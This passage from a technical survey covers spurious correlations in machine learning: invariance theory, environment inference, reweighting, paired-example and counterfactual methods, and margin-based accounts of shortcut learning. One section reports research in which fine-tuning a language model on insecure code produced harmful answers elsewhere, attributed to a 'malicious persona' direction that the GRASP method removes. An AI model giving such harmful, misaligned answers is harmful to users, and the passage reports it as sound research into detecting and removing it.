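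Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. Once there are enough environments to expose every attribute, adding more reduces the total data needed only if it increases the diversity of the environments.

The formula also assumes that the environments differ to a comparable degree in every attribute direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$. If one combination of attributes barely changes between environments, the data needed can far exceed what the formula predicts. Zhou and colleagues also assume, without deriving them, some regularity conditions on how quickly the relation to the label starts to vary as a candidate subspace moves away from the correct one.

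### When the search may take too long

A learning algorithm with enough data may still take too long to run. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Trying every possibility typically takes exponential time, which quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows.

Zhou and colleagues construct a problem with this difficulty from a simpler one. Of the many measurements in the simpler problem, the label depends on only a few, through one hidden combination. A learner can estimate how well any given combination predicts the label, but Zhou and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can find the right one. They then generate data for several environments, with the hidden combination as the core feature, and add one attribute whose coefficient differs between environments.

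Exhaustive search scores a fine grid of candidate directions. A candidate's score rises with how well it predicts the label and falls if its covariance with the label varies between environments. The grid grows exponentially with the number of measurements, but the number of examples needed to score it reliably grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a polynomial number of examples is enough. An efficient algorithm for the new problem would also solve the simpler one, because the artificial attribute can be added to the simpler problem's data. If the assumption is true, no such algorithm exists, even with only two environments.

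This worst-case result shows only that some problems are hard if the assumption holds, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly don't claim that typical datasets are among them. They motivate the assumption with planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe that planted clique is hard, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive the assumption from it.

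Also, the difficulty is in finding any predictive feature at all, which would be just as hard with one environment and no attribute.

In the Gaussian model above, by contrast, the core subspace is easy to compute once there are enough environments. The covariance between the core features and the label is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's covariances from another's leaves only attribute directions. If these differences span all the attribute directions, the core subspace consists of the directions perpendicular to them.

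### Finding an invariant set of features is NP-hard

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, attribute the computational difficulty to invariance itself. They study the problem of deciding whether any set of features has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in two environments. Checking one set takes only two regressions, but there may be far too many sets to check, as in invariant causal prediction.

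The question is provably NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. The proof translates logical formulas, whose variables must be set to true or false so that the formula holds, into pairs of covariance matrices. The learner receives these matrices exactly, so more data wouldn't help. The problem remains hard even when the environments are diverse enough to determine the right answer.

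Ordinary regression on the same matrices is easy, so the hardness here comes from the search for invariance. The result also relies on a much more widely accepted assumption than the one Zhou and colleagues make. But NP-hardness only rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every pair of matrices, and the pairs that arise in practice might be easy. Zhou and colleagues assume that randomly generated problems are hard, which would be a stronger form of hardness if true.

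Gu and colleagues note that earlier methods could estimate the invariant coefficients about as accurately as ordinary regression estimates its own, but only by exhaustive search. They propose a cheaper method, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta\cdot X)^2\big]+\lambda\sum_j v_j|\beta_j|$$

The weight $v_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when feature $j$ is included. With $\lambda=0$, the method is least squares on the pooled data. A large enough $\lambda$ gives the invariant coefficients, but computing them efficiently requires additional structure among the features. Intermediate values give a compromise between the two, as in anchor regression.

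### Four structures that make recovery easier

Zhou and colleagues list four kinds of structure, any one of which makes recovery efficient or nearly so under their regularity conditions:

- Sparse core features: the core subspace involves only a few measurements, so the learner can search small subsets. This may still take slightly more than polynomial time.
- Spectral separation: a matrix computed from the differences between environments has clearly different eigenvalues for core and attribute directions. The covariance calculation above uses this kind of structure.
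- Informative simple statistics: the attributes' correlations with the label, or similar quantities, vary noticeably between environments, while those of the core features don't. The two-clue example has this structure.
- Uncorrelated features: core features and attributes are uncorrelated within each environment, so the learner can test features one at a time.

### What the experiments found

In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues usually used four environments and 20 features, four of them core. Some attributes partly resembled core features in their stability. Exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer samples than the best computationally efficient method. But 20 features have only 4,845 subsets of size four, so exhaustive search is also quick here. The gap shows that the faster methods used the data less well, but it isn't evidence that no fast method could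 match exhaustive search.

They also varied one condition at a time. Accuracy here is the share of the selected features that really are core features.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sample size from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

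Choosing four of 20 features at random would give an accuracy of 0.20, so at $\gamma=0.1$ the method did no better than guessing. The large gain from diversity fits the theory, which predicts that $\gamma=0.1$ requires 36 times as much data as $\gamma=0.6$. But the experiments don't test the formula, because they used only four environments and the full-rank condition requires 17. Recovery was still possible because the method chose among individual features.

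The results on image datasets are harder to interpret. On a version of Colored MNIST with 2,000 training images, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. ERM, which doesn't compare environments, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM was also seven points ahead at $\gamma=0$, where the environments had no differences it could use, so that lead must have another cause.

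On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting removed the shared correlation between attribute and label from the training data. ERM also improved in this setting, as would be expected.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training a network by ERM and measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the median variation is small, they recommend collecting more diverse environments before more examples. If most of the learned features are stable, however, the median could be small even though one attribute, such as colour, is unstable.

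### Environments drawn at random

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study how many training environments a learner needs, without trying to identify core features. They assume that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if its predictor has an error rate of at most $\tau$ in all but a small share of new environments. To make this possible, they assume that some predictor in the available class $H$ has an error rate somewhat below $\tau$ in every environment. They assume nothing else about how the environments are related.

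The number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, $D$, which is the size of the largest set of environments that $H$ can split in every possible way. However the set is divided into two parts, some predictor in $H$ must have an error rate below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in the first part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second, where $\alpha$ is the margin between success and failure.

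ERM on pooled data can fail at this task, because the predictor with the lowest average error rate may still exceed $\tau$ in many environments. Dwork and colleagues instead pick the predictor whose highest error rate in any training environment is lowest. With $n$ training environments and enough data from each, the share of new environments in which it exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

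$$O\!\left(\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Here $O$ omits a constant factor. No method can do much better in general. Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this bound up to a factor of $\log^2 n$, for a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter error threshold.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that $D$ is at most a constant times the VC dimension times $\log(1/\alpha)$. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is, defined as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For rules that assign label 1 to every number below some threshold, it is 1, because no such rule gives label 1 to the higher of two numbers and label 0 to the lower. The bound implies that a class with a finite VC dimension needs only finitely many environments, and $D$ can be much smaller if the environments are similar.

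The bound assumes that each environment has enough data to estimate error reliably. Zheng (2026) argues in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* that the number of examples needed per environment falls as environments are added, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof assumes that one predictor fitted to all the environments has a training loss no higher than that of separate predictors fitted to each, which is generally false when the environments differ.

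The two-clue example shows what the guarantee of Dwork and colleagues covers. Suppose that $H$ contains only the shape rule and the colour rule, that $\tau$ is 0.3, and that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in most hospitals but only 10% of the time in one hospital in ten, which we call reversed. Then $D$ is 1, because two predictors can't split two hospitals in all four ways. The method chooses shape only if the training data include a reversed hospital, because without one, colour has the lower error rate in every training environment. The training data need 29 randomly chosen hospitals to have a 95% chance of including a reversed one.

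If only one hospital in 100 were reversed, a sample of 29 would include no reversed hospitals about 75% of the time. The method would then choose colour and have an error rate of 90% in the reversed hospitals. This would still count as success if the learner were allowed to fail in 5% of hospitals.

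## What if neither the attribute nor the environment is recorded?

Datasets merged from several sources often don't record which source each example came from, and they usually don't record the attribute either. Several methods try to recover this information from inputs and labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible in general.

Their example pools data with the agreement rates of environments A and B, where only colour's rate varies. But the same pooled data could come from two environments where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Shape is the core feature in the first case, and colour is the core feature in the second. IRM can identify the core feature in each case if it is given each image's environment, but without that information the two cases are indistinguishable.

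The general theorem extends the earlier argument about two worlds with the same training data. Lin and colleagues show that for any process that generates the pooled data, another process generates the same data but has different core features, including something that was an attribute in the original process.

### Auxiliary information in place of environment labels

A dataset may still contain other information about each example, such as the date or location of a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this information $Z$. Their method, ZIN, uses $Z$ to sort the examples into environments, searching for the split that makes the network's current features look least stable. At the same time, it trains the network to find features that stay stable under that split.

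Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know $X$, measured by the lowest achievable logarithmic loss. ZIN needs two conditions:

- For every split $\rho(Z)$, the core features satisfy $H(Y\mid X_{core},\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_{core})$. Knowing the environment adds nothing to what they reveal about the label.
- For every attribute $X_j$, some split makes $H(Y\mid X_j,\rho(Z))$ lower than $H(Y\mid X_j)$ by at least a fixed amount. The attribute's relation to the label then visibly changes.

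Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that ZIN selects the wrong features if either fails. In the two-clue example, suppose that all of A's images are older than B's. Splitting by date reduces the uncertainty about the label given the colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, but the uncertainty given the shape stays at 0.811 bits.

We can't simply construct $Z$ from the inputs and labels. If we split the images by whether shape agrees with the label, shape always indicates the correct class in one group and the wrong class in the other, so it looks completely unstable. More generally, $Z$ must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. In a task of classifying land cover from satellite data, models trained outside Africa were 66.1% accurate in Africa when location was used as $Z$, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Using climate as $Z$ gave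 only 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the information climate contains about land cover itself.

The amount of auxiliary information also matters. In a CelebA task where the label was smiling and the unrecorded attribute was gender, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's, with one other facial trait as $Z$, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given environments based on gender, reached 75.0%.

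### Treating early mistakes as minority examples

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), use no attribute or environment labels during training. They train a network by ERM and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They stop this training early because a network that fits every training example makes no mistakes. They then train a second network, counting each of the collected examples $\lambda$ times. JTT assumes that the first network relies mainly on the attribute, so that its mistakes are concentrated in the minority groups.

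In the two-clue example, a network that follows colour misclassifies exactly the 10% of images whose colour disagrees with the label. Setting $\lambda=9$ gives these images the same total weight as the other 90%, which reproduces the balanced distribution. ERM on the weighted data follows shape for any $\lambda$ between 3 and 27. Below 3 it still follows colour, and above 27 it predicts the opposite of what colour indicates.

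On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Group DRO, which uses the recorded attribute, reached 91.4%. The assumption that the first network's mistakes identify the worst group fits MultiNLI less well. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and JTT raised worst-group accuracy by less than five points.

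Labelling errors can make the method fail, because the first network misclassifies mislabelled examples too. Suppose shape always indicates the true class, and colour does so in 950 of 1,000 images. A network that follows colour misclassifies the other 50, so $\lambda=19$ balances the data. Now suppose annotators give a random 10% of images the wrong label. Of the 950 images whose shape and colour agree, 95 now count as mistakes. Of the 50 whose shape and colour disagree, five no longer count as mistakes, because their wrong label matches their colour. The network now appears to make 140 mistakes, but 95 of them are labelling errors.

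With $\lambda=19$, those 95 images have a total weight of 1,805, while the 855 correctly labelled images whose clues agree have a weight of 855. A network that fits the weighted data will therefore learn the wrong class for images whose clues agree. This happens for any $\lambda$ above 9.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each training example from a small set with reliable group labels, so someone still has to record the attribute for that set. In a test with artificial labelling errors, almost all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly.

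### Inferring the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) also starts from a trained network, called the reference model. Its method, EIIL, divides the training examples into two environments so that the relation between the reference model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. It then applies a method such as IRM or Group DRO to these environments.

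If the reference model predicts the label from colour, the most extreme split puts the images for which colour predicts the label correctly in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both, so IRM selects shape. On Colored MNIST, these environments differ more than the original ones, and EIIL had a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

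If the reference model follows shape, the same procedure splits the images by whether shape agrees with the label. Colour then has the same relation to the label in both environments, so IRM selects colour. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. EIIL did at least as well as IRM when the share was above 20%, but failed when it was below 10%, where shape was the stronger clue and ERM did well. EIIL depends on ERM having learned the wrong feature, which nobody can verify from the pooled data.

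Lin and colleagues tested the methods on both of the cases in their example, reversing the unstable clue at test.

| Method | Environments known? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several possible rules and choosing between them later. In one of their examples, a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect either the drain or the condition.

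Their method, DivDis, requires unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, where the classifier will be used. It trains a network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels, while a penalty discourages dependence between the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the target inputs. The penalty is their mutual information:

$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

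Rewarding disagreement alone would be less useful, because one head could use the same features as another and give the opposite answers. After training, someone labels a few of the target inputs on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head.

This works well if shape and colour both always match the label in training but are independent at test. One head can then use shape and another colour, and the label of a single image whose shape and colour suggest different classes shows which head to keep. Lee and colleagues report that, with perfectly correlated attributes, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

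The method assumes that several different rules fit the training data well. This is false in the original two-clue example, where the shape rule is wrong on 25% of training images and the colour rule on only 10%, so fitting the labels favours colour in every head. The target images also need the right mixture of clues. If the clues conflicted in every target image, the shape and colour rules would always give opposite answers. Their mutual information would then be as high as if they always agreed, so the penalty would discourage the pair of rules we want.

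### Pairs that differ only in what should not matter

Another source of information is pairs of inputs that share everything relevant to the label, such as photographs of the same bird against two backgrounds. Nobody has to name the attribute, because the difference between the two images shows what to ignore. Bai, Currie and colleagues use such pairs in *GRIT* to remove unstable directions from a pretrained network's features.

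Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's list of $d$ features for input $x$. For $k$ pairs, GRIT computes the differences $\delta_j=\phi(x_j)-\phi(x'_j)$ and the matrix

$$\tilde\Sigma=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^\top$$

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT removes the top $r$ of these directions from the features of every example, then trains a classifier on what is left.

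The theory assumes predictive stability, which means that the features contain a linear subspace such that the probability of the label, given an example's position in that subspace, is the same in training and test. The remaining directions are unstable. The assumption fails if the pretrained network mixes shape and colour so thoroughly that no linear projection keeps a stable relation to the label.

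The pairs must also vary in every unstable direction. Bai and colleagues prove that if GRIT removes too few directions and the classifier uses an unstable one that remains, the classifier's risk can be arbitrarily high on test distributions that satisfy predictive stability. Removing too many directions can discard useful information.

Real pairs also differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose that each difference contains random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let $g$ be the average squared size of the clean differences in the weakest unstable direction. With enough pairs, the extra risk from estimating the directions imperfectly is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most a constant factor times

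$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{g}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\eta)}{k}}$$

Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves this bound, but it doesn't help with a systematic error. If the photographer always stood closer to the bird when the background was water, every pair would also differ in the bird's size, and GRIT would remove a direction that mixed size with background.

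Bai and colleagues compared GRIT with a method that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs for the two members of a pair. The penalty acts in every direction in which the members differ, including directions that contain only noise. The comparison used 256 pairs for Colored MNIST and 240 for Waterbirds. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

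| Dataset and training method | No pairs | Penalty on differences | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Colored MNIST, IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

GRIT improved all eight tested training methods on both datasets. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO without pairs did better than ERM with GRIT, so the recorded attribute helped more than the 240 pairs did.

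A further experiment used UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. This is the pattern one would expect if each kind of pair reveals only one of the attributes.

### Generating the missing counterpart

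If no pairs exist, researchers may be able to generate them. In counterfactual augmentation, Feder and colleagues estimate how each clinical note would have looked if another caregiver had written it, then train on both versions with the same label. Unlike GRIT, this method requires a record of the attribute, which here is the caregiver.

In the two-clue example, the equivalent is to copy every image and give the copy the other colour. Colour then agrees with the label in half of the images, so ERM follows shape. Reweighting achieves the same balance but relies heavily on the few images whose colour disagrees with the label.

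Some mistakes in generating the copies are harmless. If repainting leaves the colour of a share $s$ of the images unchanged, colour agrees with the label at a rate of $0.5+0.4s$. ERM still predicts from shape if $s$ is below 62.5%.

Changing the core features is more dangerous. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver might add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on information such as medications and laboratory results before estimating the effect of a caregiver's style. They assume that, among patients who match on this information, which caregiver a patient sees is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. This assumption is false if staff assigned patients based on unrecorded symptoms.

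Their error bound includes the average distance between the distribution of generated notes and the distribution of notes each caregiver would have written. Collecting more notes reduces this term only if it also improves the generator.

In the 2023 experiments, the method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 when predicting clinical conditions from notes outside the training dataset. On restaurant reviews with an artificial correlation, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with counterfactual augmentation. It was only 62% when a language model generated extra examples without matching. In simulations with a strong correlation, augmentation beat the alternatives even when the generated examples moved only about 20% of the way to the new attribute value.

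### A spurious direction in the weights

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the attribute in how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this by a malicious persona that accompanies the coding task throughout the dataset. The persona corresponds to the attribute, although the model generates text instead of classifying inputs.

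They treat the weight change as a sum of contributions from the training examples, each with a persona part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

- The persona part has the same pattern in every example and varies only in strength.
- The average task part is spread roughly evenly over $r$ directions, because the task has many subtasks.
- The persona part is much larger than the average task part, because the persona is more surprising to the pretrained model.

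The dominant pattern in the weight change should then be close to the persona's. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the leading singular vectors of the weight change, which describe its dominant pattern, and let $u_S$ and $v_S$ describe the persona's pattern. Write $a$ for the average size of the persona part, $m$ for the size of the average task part, $\tau$ for the variation between examples and $N$ for their number. The guarantee is

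$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt r}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{a\sqrt N}\right)$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match. If $a$ is five times $m$ and $r$ is 16, the match is at least 0.9 with unlimited data. If $a$ equals $m$ and $r$ is 4, the bound is 0, which is uninformative because the left-hand side can't be negative. More examples wouldn't help, since they only shrink the last term.

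Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, arguing that the method is right not to identify a factor that isn't dominant. But the algorithm always extracts a dominant pattern, and if the task is simple, that pattern may belong to the task. They suggest inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

The GRASP method fine-tunes the model once to find the pattern, then starts again from the pretrained model. In the second run, it subtracts the pattern's component from every gradient. This prevents the model from learning a new reliance on the pattern but preserves what the pretrained model had already stored there.

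| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

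The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. In the financial experiment, the pretrained model had a right-leaning probability of 0.336 and a task score of 1.69, so GRASP undid only part of the damage from fine-tuning. Because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets on which their assumptions were plausible, the results are weak evidence about what happens when those assumptions fail.

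### Attribute labels in the validation data

A method that needs no attribute labels for training may still need them for choosing its settings. For JTT in the two-clue example, any $\lambda$ below 3 gives an accuracy of 90% on validation data from the training distribution, and any $\lambda$ between 3 and 27 gives 75%. Choosing $\lambda$ by average accuracy therefore gives the colour rule again, while choosing it by worst-group accuracy gives the shape rule but requires validation images whose colours are recorded.

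In 2021, Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters for JTT and two other methods that don't use attribute labels in training, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. Learning from Failure also gives more weight to examples that are difficult for a first network. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fixed fraction of training examples with the highest losses. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

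| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy drops by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when the validation set has no attribute labels. The labelled set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

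Creager and colleagues also tuned EIIL on worst-group accuracy for online comments, and Bai and colleagues used group labels to choose GRIT's settings on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 15% when they tuned without attribute labels, but it still needs target labels to choose a head. Recording the attribute for a small validation set takes much less work than recording it for all the training data, but Liu and colleagues point out that someone still has to know which correlation to worry about.

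## Why do trained networks use the attribute when a better predictor fits the data?

In the two-clue example, ERM relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. If shape always agreed with the label, using colour would not improve accuracy on the training distribution, and the shape rule would be the best predictor for every distribution in the family.

Trained networks often use the attribute even when a better predictor fits the data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, count Waterbirds and CelebA among the tasks with a better predictor, because the bird's body and the person's hair colour determine the labels.

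### Tasks that ought to be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the cause in tasks from which they had removed the more obvious difficulties. They imposed five constraints:

- The core features determine the label.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and test.
- The core features and the attribute are independent given the label.
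- The attribute takes only two values in training.
- The input lists the core features and the attribute separately.

Each constraint rules out a different explanation for the failure. Without the last one, for example, a network might fail because it can't separate the bird from the background.

The failure is surprisingly hard to reproduce under these constraints. Suppose the two classes are coded as 1 and −1, shape always equals the label, and colour usually does. A linear classifier computes a score $w_s s+w_c c$ from shape $s$ and colour $c$, and predicts the class with the same sign. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so the margin is positive if the prediction is right.

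Many pairs of weights classify every example correctly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with the logarithmic loss, it approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the simple task just described, this classifier gives colour zero weight, however strong the correlation.

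### Geometric skew

The simple task lacks variation within each class. Suppose instead that 90% of images have a clear shape, with a score of 2.5 in the direction of the correct class, and 10% have an ambiguous shape, with a score of 0.5. Colour is still 1 or −1. In a training set of 100 images, colour agrees with the label in 90 and disagrees in 10. There is a 35% chance that none of those 10 has an ambiguous shape.

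If none does, a classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 to give the ambiguous images a margin of 1, so its squared weight is 4. The maximum-margin classifier gives shape and colour a weight of 2/3 each. It also satisfies every training example, and its squared weights add up to only 0.89.

| Image | Margin with shape alone | Maximum-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| clear shape, colour right | 5 | 2.33 |
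| ambiguous shape, colour right | 1 | 1 |
| clear shape, colour wrong | 5 | 1 |
| ambiguous shape, colour wrong (only at test) | 1 | −0.33 |

Colour helps the classifier label ambiguous images, and the few training images with the wrong colour are clear enough that it still labels them correctly. It therefore makes no mistakes in training, but at test it misclassifies every ambiguous image with the wrong colour. A single ambiguous image with the wrong colour in the training set would have reduced the weight on colour to zero.

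Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. In real image data, they found that the maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows. They suspect that this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they treat the growth as an observation and don't prove it. Fitting a few exceptions from the core features therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset from them.

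Define the length of a list of weights as the square root of the sum of their squares. Let $r$ be the length needed to fit the exceptions from the core features alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples that way. For an attribute coded as 1 and −1, they prove that its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt r\le w_c\le \frac{1}{r}-1$$

In the example, $r = 0.4/2 = 0.2$, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual value is 0.67. As the exceptions become rarer, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the colour then reduces a margin by about 2, which turns a margin of 1 into a mistake. As the correlation disappears, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches 0.

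### Statistical skew

Nobody trains forever, so gradient descent may stop well before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. To see what difference this makes, return to the task in which shape always has size 1. Let colour agree with the label at rate $p$, and use the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the logarithmic one. If the weights start at zero and change continuously, they satisfy

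$$w_s+w_c=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_s-w_c=\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$$

after training for time $t$. The left-hand sides are the margins of images whose colour is right and wrong. With $p=0.9$, the weights develop as follows.

| Training time | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Colour relative to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.9 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

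The weight on colour grows early in training, when all examples have similar losses and the majority determines the direction of each step. That weight never shrinks. Colour's relative influence falls only because the weight on shape keeps growing, and halving it from its value at training time t takes until about time t². Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence declines at this logarithmic rate for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

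In this example, the network still predicts the right label for all four combinations of shape and colour. It makes a mistake only if the colour at test is more extreme than in training, 3.8 times as strong if training stopped at time 100. Statistical skew therefore leaves a network vulnerable to more extreme colours, but does not necessarily make it wrong when the colours are reversed.

An experiment to isolate the effect in neural networks used two copies of each image, one with the attribute agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication doesn't change which examples are hard, so it adds no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the attribute, for both digits and photographs.

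### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

An overparameterised network is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while reweighting the groups so that each had equal influence. The table shows worst-group error.

| Dataset | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Models that fit all training data, test |
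|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as models got larger. The large models had no training errors in the minority groups but did worst on new examples from them, so they seem to have memorised the minority examples. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. Making the models larger therefore removed a benefit of reweighting, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

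Sagawa and colleagues argue that networks use the attribute because they tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In their simulation, each of the 3,000 training examples has 100 noisy core measurements and 100 much cleaner attribute measurements, and the attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time. A model that follows the attribute has to memorise 300 exceptions. The core measurements together indicate the correct class only about 84% of the time, so a model that follows them has to memorise about 480 examples. The largest models did best when every combination of label and attribute was equally common, or when the attribute's signal was removed.

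The maximum-margin classifier shows why reweighting can stop working. Counting an exception ten times doesn't change the requirement that its margin be at least 1, so the classifier stays the same. Discarding majority examples can change the classifier, because this removes some of the hard ones. In the experiments, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

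*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ERM without reweighting. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the attribute and test loss, so some reliance can improve predictions while the correlation lasts.

### Margins without overparameterisation

Puli and colleagues argue that the bias towards large margins is enough to make even small models rely on the attribute. Their example has 1,000 training images, each described by 300 numbers. One number is the shape, which always equals the label, and another is the colour, which agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise.

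A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logarithmic loss labelled every training image correctly, but got fewer than 40% of test images right when colour's agreement with the label fell to 10%. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so the optimisation had not got stuck.

Because colour is ten times as large as shape, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Colour gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, but the classifier can use noise to correct those. Suppose there are 10 exceptions, and the noise weights are proportional to the sum of the exceptions' noise, each multiplied by its label. This adds about 298 units to each exception's margin, since its own noise is part of the sum, but changes any other image's margin by only about 55 units in either direction. A small multiple of these weights can therefore correct the exceptions with little effect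 on the other images, but it doesn't help with new exceptions.

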